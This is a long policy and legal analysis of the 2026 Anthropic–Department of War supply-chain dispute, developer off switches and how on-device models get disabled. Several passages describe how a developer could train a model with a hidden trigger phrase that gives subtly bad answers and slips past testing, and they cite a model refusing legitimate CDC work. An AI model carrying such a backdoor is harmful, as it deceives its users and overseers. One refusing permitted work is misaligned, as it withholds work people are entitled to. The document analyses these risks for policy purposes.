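Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. Both limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see whether the department followed them.

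For a long time, the department did not object to the limits. While they were in place, one of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause into every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI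 makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

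Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments that needed to phase it out six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation. He also forbade anyone doing business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, but required Anthropic to keep serving his department for up to six months.

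The agencies didn't need Anthropic's help to cut off their own staff's access to Claude. The Office of Personnel Management announced that it had blocked Claude that same day, the General Services Administration suspended it on a platform that other agencies use, and Homeland Security set up firewall blocks. The Department of War, which depended on Claude more heavily, gave its units 180 days to remove it, presumably because replacing it would take work.

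Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, after the announcement, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### From an off switch to a poisoned update

Michael had also written the four-page memorandum that was the only analysis behind the designation. In it he warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He did not describe any technical means Anthropic could use to disable or change the model.

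He also warned of "drift", in which Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed Claude model does not take in new data from Anthropic, so it cannot drift in that way. It can still become outdated, but this can happen even if the supplier is not hostile.

Michael argued, in part, that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies.

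Even by Michael's account, the phone call would have been a request for permission. An officer who did not make it might have put the department or its contractor in breach of contract, but Anthropic would not have known, and could not have shut Claude off if it had found out. Claude would have answered or refused as its training led it to. A commander might reasonably object to needing a company's permission at all, but that is an objection to the contract, which the department could refuse to sign.

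Michael's other example had the same weakness. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a comment to one of the department's software suppliers. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to it.

The government's argument changed once Anthropic challenged it in court. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". The concern was now that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version before delivering it.

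Judge Lin treated this change as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. On poisoning, she noted that the department tests every version and decides when to install it. The department had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions and never claimed to have found any.

The fear of a poisoned model is more reasonable than the fear of a remote switch, because poisoning doesn't require the developer to have access after delivery. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then to give subtly bad answers. Tests built from realistic military scenarios would probably catch a model that openly refuses to help plan an air strike, but they could easily miss a hidden trigger because the testers wouldn't know which phrase to try.

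But the same is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. Judge Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism of the department, which the Constitution protects. She saw no sign that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with an operation or planned to.

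### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from defence purchases for national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 9 March, Anthropic filed a case in California challenging his use of the first law and another in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, challenging his use of the second.

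| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, by Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Fear the ruling turned on | Sabotage, first by remote shutdown and then by poisoned updates | Restrictions built into Claude, combined with the contract dispute |
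| Free speech and due process | The government violated both | The government violated neither |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld |

Under section 3252, a supply-chain risk exists when an adversary might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or subvert it in some other way. Judge Lin read this as covering hidden acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly told the department what it would not agree to, and she did not think a supplier became an adversary by being stubborn in negotiations. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. In particular, the record contained no evidence that he had considered a less drastic measure, such as buying from someone else.

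Her order left the department free to choose its own AI suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order telling military contractors to cut all ties with the company. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, note that she entered final judgment along with the ruling.

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military gets vital AI technology during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the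 May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

Section 4713 gave the department an easier case to make because it does not require an adversary and covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design as well as sabotage it. Anthropic argued in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that Congress had nevertheless aimed the law at intentional sabotage by hostile, anti-American actors, and that Hegseth had bypassed the law's procedures without the kind of emergency that would excuse doing so.

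Katsas wrote the majority opinion rejecting Anthropic's challenge. He wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

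That last phrase sounds like the remote switch from Michael's memorandum, but nobody in the California case was still claiming that Anthropic could send a signal to a deployed model. A model its maker cannot contact can "shut down" only if its training leads it to refuse a task or if it breaks down on its own. The passage therefore makes most sense as a worry about limits that the developer builds in before delivery, which stay with the weights wherever they go.

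Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" cannot justify a blacklisting under this law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a reprint of an ABC News report (2026). Judge Lin read the other law similarly. Both judges thought concealment is what makes a supplier dangerous, and no one could point to anything Anthropic had hidden.

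The rulings interpret different laws, so they don't strictly contradict each other on the definition of a supply-chain risk. They are much harder to reconcile on the constitutional claims. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and given it no chance to respond beforehand, but the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments against a designation made at almost the same time and for much the same reasons.

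The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Judge Lin's judgment still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, and with military contractors on non-defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's earlier temporary order had been on hold, at both sides' request, to await the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

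### Limits trained into the weights

The D.C. Circuit's decision matters to other developers because it concerns limits trained into a model, which still work on a closed network. If the majority's view stands, the department can treat such limits as a security risk even when the developer cannot access the copy after delivery.

The clearest evidence in the California record for the claim that Claude's restrictions made it unreliable comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, whose staff found in 2025 that Claude refused some of their prompts. An agency that studies dangerous germs may well ask questions that would look alarming from anyone else. The episode shows that a developer's caution can get in the way of legitimate government work.

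But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Claude Gov exists partly to avoid such refusals, and according to Anthropic's undisputed evidence, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, apart from the argument over usage terms. The two disputed prohibitions were contract terms, and nothing in Judge Lin's account suggests that Claude Gov had refused a military task because of them. The majority accepted the department's prediction of what Anthropic might build into a later version.

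There are reasons to accept it. A refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed, and judges are badly placed to predict how a new kind of software will behave in combat. Anthropic had also told the department that certain uses violated its deepest values, so the idea that it might one day train Claude to refuse them is not absurd. A company could openly train a model to do this, and many people would think it should.

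The department has a defence, though, because it tests each model before installing it. If a new version of Claude refused to select targets, testers who asked it to would find out, and the department could keep the old version or buy a different model. Testing works well against refusals the developer has disclosed, but less well against refusals that appear only in rare situations, which the developer may not know about either. For example, a model trained to be careful about harming civilians might refuse an unusual request that no tester thought of, even though nobody intended it to.

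A developer that wants to keep some limits in a government model would therefore be wise to write them down and supply test prompts that trigger them. The department could then check that the model refuses what the developer said it would refuse and very little else. This openness should protect the developer under Judge Lin's or Henderson's reading of the law. It might not under the majority's reading, because Anthropic was about as open as a company can be about what it would not allow.

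A lease on a classified copy would be riskier still, because it really could stop the model during an operation, which is what Michael accused Anthropic of being able to do. The department could hardly call the lease sabotage if it had agreed to it in writing. But a developer that hid a lease in its software without such an agreement would fit even the narrower definition in section 3252.

### How far the record can be trusted

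The statement that Anthropic cannot touch its deployed models comes from the company's own sworn declarations. Its chief science officer and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, both made one, and Ramasamy's contains most of the technical detail. Judge Lin granted summary judgment without holding a trial or sending an expert to inspect a classified network. A court can do this when there is no genuine dispute about the important facts, and there was none here because the government offered no evidence against the declarations.

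Anthropic had a strong interest in proving that it lacked control, so an outsider might discount its executives' sworn statements. The government's failure to answer them is better evidence. The government controlled the networks, and its own engineers had access to the machines and could have looked for a connection back to Anthropic. A log entry showing one would have greatly strengthened its case. Instead, the government abandoned the claim, and even relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing when that suited its own argument. The government may have found something and kept it secret, but it had put its entire record on the public docket and did not say it was withholding anything.

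The record makes it very likely that Anthropic had no live access to Claude on these networks in 2026. It is much weaker evidence on whether the weights contain hidden behaviour. The declarations and the department's tests are both evidence against this, but an executive can swear only to what he knows, and a rogue employee or an intruder could have tampered with the training without telling him. Nobody yet has a reliable way to read a model's weights and rule out a hidden trigger. Anthropic's evidence that its models could not "change on their own" does not rule one out either, since a trigger would have been there from the first day.

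The findings also apply only to these deployments. Anthropic had Fable 5 withdrawn from every customer in one evening three months after Michael's memorandum, but that does not show Michael was right, because Anthropic itself ran some of the machines involved and its commercial partners were willing to help with the rest. Another developer might be able to shut down a model on a classified network if it delivered the model on different terms, for instance with its own cleared staff administering the servers on site.

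The prime contractor gets little attention in Judge Lin's order, although it may be the only company outside the government that could stop a copy of Claude Gov. A contractor that hosts the model presumably has administrators who can turn it off. Anthropic's agreements with such partners included its usage terms, so if Anthropic believed the department was using Claude for mass surveillance, it could demand that the contractor enforce those terms. The contractor would then have to either break its agreement with Anthropic or cut off the US military, and Anthropic could not see any prompts to prove its case.

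## Why governments resist a supplier's off switch

The Department of War feared an off switch that Anthropic did not have. Governments would have more reason to worry about a real one, because a supplier that can stop a dangerous model can also stop one that soldiers or hospitals need.

### The case against the switch

Suppose an air-defence unit sorts its radar reports with a model that runs on a lease and obeys shutdown commands from its developer. The unit could lose the model because the developer objects to the war, or because a government orders the developer to cut the unit off. It could also lose the model without the developer intending it, if the licence server is down for longer than the lease allows or a thief with the developer's signing key sends the shutdown command.

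Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with President Trump, filed the only amicus brief (an argument from someone outside the case) for the government in the D.C. Circuit. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology may endanger operations even if it intends no sabotage. This argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives, so Thayer could still make it while agreeing with Judge Karen Henderson, who said at the May hearing that she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

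Some of these dangers have already occurred outside the battlefield. Microsoft chose to withdraw cloud and AI services from an Israeli military unit in 2025, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide in 2026 because of a government order. Outages are common enough in ordinary software that military planners have to expect them. Theft of a developer's shutdown key is more speculative, but it could do more harm because one key might stop every copy at once.

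The government's supporters also argue from democratic accountability. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, says that officials who answer to the public, not company executives, should make decisions about war. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not a supplier's chief executive.

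A supplier's limits can be hard to apply even when both sides accept them. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that a senior official said the two uses Anthropic prohibited had a large grey area, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each case with the company. For example, an officer might switch on a system that then shoots down incoming missiles without asking anyone. If missiles sometimes carry crews or the system sometimes hits aircraft, it may be unclear whether using it counts as autonomous killing, and an officer with seconds to act can't wait for the supplier's lawyers to decide.

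The official also admitted that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because other companies' models were behind in specialised government work. A supplier in that position can gain just by threatening to use an off switch. OpenAI got a new agreement from SpaceX after threatening to cut off Cursor, even though Cursor had other models it could use. A ministry with no substitute would have much less bargaining power.

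### The case for an outside check

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes a possible deployment in which Claude identifies a military target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the weapon. The majority called the technology's potential for misuse obvious, although it ruled against Anthropic.

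A developer may learn something about such a model that the military does not know. If the developer finds after delivery that the model mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles in snow, stopping the model quickly could save lives. The military runs its own tests and understands its operations better than the developer does, but it might not have tested the model in snow.

A more reliable model could make mass surveillance worse, because the danger comes from whoever holds the copy rather than from a fault in the model. A contract for "all lawful uses" lets the government's own lawyers make the first decision about what is lawful, and on a classified programme they make it in secret. A court can overrule them, but only if someone finds out about the programme and has the right to sue. A supplier that can refuse provides another check on the government.

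An off switch is not a very good check on government abuse. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, so it would not have known when to use one. It would have needed to read classified prompts to police the department, and the government would probably have objected to that even more than to the switch. An off switch is therefore much more useful for shutting down a model with a fault the developer has discovered than for stopping abuse it only suspects.

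Supporters of Anthropic also deny that a supplier's terms amount to a veto over the military. The government can buy another model, and Anthropic accepted in court that the department was free to do so. Anthropic added that a real saboteur would have signed the department's contract and said nothing. This is a good reply to the charge of bad faith, but it does not address Thayer's worry about a well-meaning supplier.

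Fifteen amicus briefs supported Anthropic, from groups including former military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. One came from four technology trade associations whose members sell to the government. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) points to a contradiction between the department's claim that Anthropic was an urgent threat and its conduct. The department required six more months of service from Anthropic and reportedly expanded its use of the company's newer Mythos model during the lawsuit.

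The contradiction weakens the claim of urgency more than the claim of risk. A government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more serious. Similarly, an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, found serious legal problems with the blacklisting but accepted that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised real concerns about the supplier's reliability.

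### What American procurement rules do

In January 2026, Hegseth instructed that the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. The clause governs what the military may do with a model, but does not by itself remove the developer's ability to shut the model off. A developer could agree to every lawful use and still run the model on its own machines, where it could stop the model in seconds. Doing so because it disliked a lawful operation would probably break the contract, but the military would already have lost the use of the model in that operation.

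Conversely, a developer can keep strict terms without having an off switch, as Anthropic did on the classified networks. A department that worries mainly about suddenly losing access should therefore care more about who runs the machine than about which uses are permitted.

American law also encourages agencies to accept suppliers' ordinary terms. TechNet explains that for over thirty years Congress has told agencies to buy commercial technology where practicable, to get it faster and at lower cost. These contracts traditionally use commercial terms, with extra clauses only where the law requires them or where they match normal commercial practice. A government contract could therefore include a software company's usual right to suspend a customer, unless a required clause or the negotiators override it.

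After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier's right to cut off access might count against it. The law behind the Pentagon's ban, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. The majority held that this does not require a bad motive. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the government could now treat an online software provider as a supply-chain risk merely because it can cut off access for non-payment, or a company merely because it can push updates to an application.

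This reading may go too far. The court was considering restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, not unpaid invoices. An agency head must also still find in writing that a ban is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the court applied that last requirement leniently, accepting the department's wish for a "clean break" instead of a slow review of each system that used Claude. A supplier therefore can't be confident that the requirement for a written finding would protect it, even if the government knew about the switch when it signed the contract.

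The government's own way of cutting off a supplier is slow by comparison. National Law Review explains that the ban reaches other contractors through individual contracts, mainly under a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, which bars contractors from using a prohibited product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether that covers a contractor's Claude-based payroll tool, for example, so some contractors may remove Anthropic's products completely to be safe.

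Code that a model has already written also keeps running after the model is removed. TechNet says that contractors have used Claude to write code throughout their products, often without recording which lines it wrote. If a contractor lost access to Claude, or Anthropic stopped the model, tools that send questions to Claude would break, but programs it had helped write would still run.

*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, reports the Justice Department's position in the California case that the designation under section 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military national security system. The department could still forbid this by other means. Its position is surprisingly relaxed, because if it seriously suspected Anthropic of planting hidden flaws,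 code for those systems would be an obvious place to look for them.

The department gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests how long an orderly replacement takes. By that measure, if a supplier stopped a widely used model with a month's notice, the military would have about five months less than it needed to replace it.

### What other suppliers agreed to

The Pentagon made the same demand of OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2026 the military was using their models only in unclassified settings, according to Axios, and all three had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. The senior official claimed that one of them had accepted "all lawful purposes" for both classified and unclassified work, and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. The official did not name the company that had accepted, and had an interest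 in making Anthropic look isolated.

A company can lift guardrails by changing its usage policy, turning off the filters around a model, or training a version that refuses less. Changing the policy alone leaves the model just as likely to refuse, so an officer could have permission for a task and still get no help with it. If the company turns off its filters, it may lose its best source of information about misuse.

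These changes don't show whether the company can still stop the model. A developer that serves an unclassified tool over the internet can stop it, however permissive its terms are. If the developer moves the same model to a classified network that the government or a contractor runs, it may lose that ability even if its usage policy stays the same. This probably happened with OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos.

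Google advertises that it has no remote off switch for its air-gapped Gemini. This is a sensible promise to make to a defence ministry, but it means that if Google discovers a dangerous fault, it must persuade the ministry to act. The ministry might reasonably keep using a faulty model during a war if the alternative is no model.

### When the supplier is foreign

A European ministry that buys an American model has to worry about the American government as well as the supplier. When that government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a promise from Anthropic never to abandon its European customers would have made no difference, because the company was obeying the law.

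The order lasted 18 days and was not aimed at Europe, so it is only modest evidence of what the United States would do to an ally in a dispute, but it is much better evidence that such an order would work. European governments have also seen the effect of American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, although the European Union's own sanctions on Nayara show that the United States is not the only one with this power.

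Suppliers now sell "sovereign" systems to customers who fear being cut off. The term covers arrangements that would work very differently if the US government ordered an American company to stop serving a European government.

| Arrangement | What would probably happen |
|---|---|
| American model in an American company's cloud, with the servers in Europe | The model stops within hours, because the company still runs the servers |
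| Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, if it follows the rules of that cloud | The local operator disconnects and keeps the model running for up to 12 months |
| Gemini on Google's air-gapped hardware | The model keeps running until it needs a repair, a reload or an update that only Google can provide |
| Mistral model on the government's own servers | The model keeps running, since the government has the weights and Mistral is French |

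The location of the data centre matters least to whether a supplier can switch off a model. Using a server in Frankfurt protects a ministry from some legal demands for its data, but an American administrator can switch off a model there as easily as one in Virginia.

The local operator of Google Cloud Dedicated would be technically able to keep the model running, but the United States might threaten to sanction it for doing so. An operator with American customers might give in even though no American law directly bound it. The ministry would still have twelve months, which is enough time to find another model and longer than Anthropic's customers got in June.

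Mistral offers the strongest protection against an American order, at least for copies the customer already holds. The French government or the European Union could still pressure Mistral, so a ministry outside the EU would remain dependent on a foreign supplier. The servers will also usually contain American chips. An export ban would not stop those chips from working, but it could make them hard to replace when they fail.

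Choosing a supplier for its nationality can leave a government with a worse model. A tax office that accepts a weaker model for ten years to avoid an outage of a few weeks has probably chosen badly, though an army might consider the same choice worthwhile. Many governments could do better by using the best model they can buy for daily work and keeping a second one on their own servers as a backup. They would need to test the second model regularly, because instructions written for one model often work badly on another.

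### Ways to share the switch

The simplest compromise leaves the switch with the government and gives the developer a right to ask for its use. In the ambulance example, the developer would send its evidence to a named officer, who would have to stop the model or explain in writing within 24 hours why not. The developer has no access to the network, so a thief or a foreign court could not stop the model through the developer. The arrangement works well for faults, because the military also wants to avoid shooting at ambulances, but it does nothing about deliberate misuse by the government.

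An agreed notice period would deal with most commercial disputes. The supplier could promise 180 days' notice before withdrawing a deployed model over money, a change of ownership or a disagreement about policy. The department gave itself the same period to remove Claude. The notice would give the government time to finish an operation and find a replacement. But a notice period can't cover an urgent safety fault, and the supplier would still have to obey a legal order in its own country.

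Joint authorisation would require more than one party to order a stop. Suppose each party acts independently and, in a given year, has a probability *p* of ordering a stop wrongly, through a mistake or a stolen key, and a probability *q* of failing to order one that is needed. If there are two parties and both must agree, the chance of a wrongful stop falls to *p*², but the chance of missing a necessary one rises to 2*q* − *q*². If any two of three parties can order a stop, the chances are 3*p*² − 2*p*³ and 3*q*² − 2*q*³. The table uses invented values of 1% for *p* and 10% for *q*.

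| Who must order the stop | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of missing a necessary stop |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier alone | 1% | 10% |
| The supplier and the government together | 0.01% | 19% |
| Any two of the supplier, the government and an independent body | 0.03% | 2.8% |

Requiring two of the three parties to agree misses the fewest necessary stops. Its chance of a wrongful stop is higher than when the supplier and the government must both agree, but still far lower than when the supplier decides alone. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the parties err independently. The same false report could mislead two of them at once. And if the government itself is misusing the model, it will refuse to order a stop every time, not 10% of the time. The supplier and the independent body would then both have to act, and if each still fails to do so 10% of the time, 19% of necessary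 stops would be missed.

A government would also notice that two outsiders could overrule it in the middle of a war. The Department of War seems unlikely to accept this for a weapon, given how it reacted to two lines in a usage policy. A police force might accept it for a surveillance tool, particularly if a judge were the independent party, because police in many countries already need a judge's permission to tap a phone.

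An independent body could also hold the key alone and renew a lease for as long as the government kept to agreed rules. Its staff, unlike the supplier's, could have security clearances and read the prompts, so they would have some idea when to stop renewing. They would need to be independent, and an official whom the president can dismiss is less independent than a judge. A European buyer might prefer a European key-holder, who could keep renewing the lease after the US government had told the American developer to stop.

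All of these arrangements except the government's own switch and the promise of notice need a technical lock, which would sit on a machine the government holds. Confidential computing could make the lock hard to remove, but an intelligence agency is better equipped than almost any other customer to attack the hardware. Someone would also have to carry each lease renewal into a classified network by hand. If that person could not reach a ship at sea or a base under attack, the model there would stop working when the people on site might need it most.

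## Updating, deleting and disabling models on devices

Phones and laptops are online far more often than classified networks, and the companies that supply their software can usually change it without asking the owner. But the same model may be on hundreds of millions of devices, and many of their owners don't know they have it. How quickly a developer can stop these copies depends on who delivers the model and on how long people leave their devices offline or out of date.

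### How a model gets onto a device

Apple delivers its on-device model with the operating system. According to Apple, the latest version of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, becomes available automatically when the owner of a suitable device updates to the 27.0 software. It takes up to 14 GB of storage on some devices, and the device removes older models as it downloads new ones. Other companies' apps can use the same model. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* page tells app makers to check that the model is available and to have something else to show if it isn't.

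On Android phones, a system service called AICore downloads Gemini Nano, Google's small model, and shares it among apps. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore also handles updates, so app makers do not have to. Until June 2026, AICore was an ordinary app in Google's store. Jetstream, a technology blog, reports that Google now delivers it as a system component.

Google's Chrome browser downloads Gemini Nano to computers as well. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the download normally starts when something first calls one of the browser's AI functions. Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor to decide whether to fetch a larger version, a smaller one or none. If the user closes Chrome partway through, the download will resume as long as they reopen the browser within 30 days.

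App makers can also supply the model themselves. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Google staff recommend this to those who want more control over how they deploy it. The model may then come from a third company. If a travel app used a small translation model made by Mistral, for instance, Mistral might have no connection to the phone.

### A stop, step by step

If Google discovered that one version of Gemini Nano gave dangerous medical advice, it could begin by removing that version from its download servers. This would leave existing copies in place, but it would prevent new downloads and require no action on the devices themselves.

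Google could then turn off the affected features with a server setting, a short instruction that an app or browser collects from its maker. The privacy researcher Alexander Hanff reports in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that Chrome starts the download once a Google server marks the user's browser profile as eligible. Google could presumably use a similar setting to turn a feature off within hours on online computers, but the weights would stay on the disk.

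Apple already switches features off by location. Apple Intelligence does not work on an iPhone bought outside mainland China while the owner is in mainland China and has an Apple account registered there. Apple does not explain how the phone checks these conditions or what happens if it is offline.

The next step is to replace the model or delete it. Chrome looks for a new version of Gemini Nano whenever the browser starts, downloads it in the background and switches over without a pause. Someone who leaves the browser open for three weeks could therefore use the faulty version for that long. Each update is a complete new file, because the weights differ too much between versions for a small patch. Replacing a 4 GB model on 500 million computers would mean sending two billion gigabytes.

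Deleting a model takes only a short instruction, and Chrome can do it at any time, even while the model is answering a prompt. Google lists three reasons for deletion: the disk is nearly full, an employer's policy forbids the model, or the user has not met other conditions for 30 days. The list does not include an emergency order from Google, but Google writes the browser and could add one.

Employers can already order a browser to delete its model. Microsoft's *Settings for GenAI local foundational model* describes a policy for its Edge browser that blocks the download and deletes any existing model without a restart. An IT department could clear the model from every managed computer that is online, probably within hours. Users can mistake such a deletion for a fault. Li (2026) asked other developers about a model that had vanished from Chrome in the May 2026 post *The LLM has suddenly become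 unavailable (Version 148.0.7778.168 (Official Build) (arm64))*, and one suggested checking whether this kind of policy was on.

Apple would probably take longer to replace a faulty model, because it updates the model along with the operating system. Its documentation lists three versions of the model, one for systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. A fault in the oldest version would remain on every phone whose owner had not updated, although Apple might be able to turn off the affected features sooner.

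The developer also has to keep the old version from coming back. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, an Android phone keeps both the old and new models for up to three days after an update, so that it can revert if the new one fails. Reverting is sensible when the risk is a crash, but not when Google withdrew the old model because it was dangerous.

App makers can sometimes block an old version of a model. An iPhone app could refuse to use Apple's model on any system older than 26.4, since the model's version follows the system's. A website that uses Chrome's model can't check for old versions this way, because Google deliberately hides the version from websites' code, as one of its engineers told Ellis (2025).

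If all this fails, the platform can remove the whole app. Taking an app out of the store stops new installations but leaves the existing ones. Google's Play Protect service can disable or delete an app that Google considers harmful. Apple can revoke the certificate that some apps need to run. When it revoked Facebook's in 2019, Facebook's internal apps stopped opening. Removing an app can destroy whatever the user kept in it, much as a student lost his homework when Amazon deleted *1984* from Kindles.

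Stopping the local model may send the user's requests to another model. Google offers app makers a tool that automatically passes requests to its larger Gemini models in the cloud when Gemini Nano is unavailable. The app keeps working, but text that the user expected to stay on the phone now goes to a server. The bad medical advice will also continue if the larger model has the same fault. The developer should therefore check where requests will go before deleting the local model.

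### Who has to act, and what the user can keep

When Apple or Google supplies both the model and the platform, one company can take most of these steps. In the travel app, Mistral would have to ask the app maker for a new version, the store would have to distribute it, and the phone's owner would have to install it. Any of the three could cause a delay. Mistral could ask Apple or Google to remove the app, but they would have to judge a danger in a model they did not make, and would probably want good evidence before deleting another company's product.

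App makers cannot change Gemini Nano, which is shared between apps, yet Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes them solely responsible for the safety of their apps. If the model gives dangerous advice inside a pharmacy's app, the pharmacy can switch the feature off or add its own filter, but it must wait for Google to change the model itself.

The app should at least be able to handle losing the model. Google's *GenAI Summarization API* has apps check whether a feature is available before using it, and Apple requires a similar check. In *Foundation Models as part of OS*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, one app maker concluded that on-device AI has to be a "nice-to-have" rather than the core of a product. Treating it as optional limits what app makers can build, but fewer apps should break if the model suddenly becomes unavailable.

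Users can also disable some models. On iOS 26, turning off Apple Intelligence removed its models from the device, according to UW–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence*. The first test version of iOS 27 lacked this switch, according to Manual do Usuário's *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27*, and Apple's guide to the finished version does not mention one. *Why is SystemLanguageModel.default.availability tied to user enabling talk* describes another way to block the model, which a tester found. The system reported the model as unavailable to apps unless the user had enabled Siri by voice or by the side button.

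A user can fairly easily keep a withdrawn model on a computer. Chrome stores Gemini Nano as a file called weights.bin in the user's profile folder, and anyone can copy it to another disk before Chrome deletes it. Chrome would not use that copy, but a skilled person might get it to run in other software. An iPhone's owner can't normally open the folders where the system keeps its models, but they could keep the phone offline and continue using the model there.

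Such copies pose limited danger for now because the models are small. Google describes versions of Gemini Nano with two or four billion parameters, while the Mistral Large model that companies run on their own servers has 123 billion.

### How many devices a stop reaches

A device can't obey a new order until it next connects to the internet. Let *s* be the share of devices that will ever reconnect, and τ the average number of days they take to do it. Assume that a device is as likely to reconnect on one day as on any other, however long it has already been offline. Of the devices that will reconnect, the proportion still waiting after *t* days is then e^(−t/τ), so the share of all devices that the order has reached is

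s(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

If 90% of devices reconnect and take five days on average to do so, the order reaches 16% of all devices after a day, 68% after a week and 90% after a month. The remaining 10% never receive it, which would leave 50 million copies of a model installed on 500 million devices.

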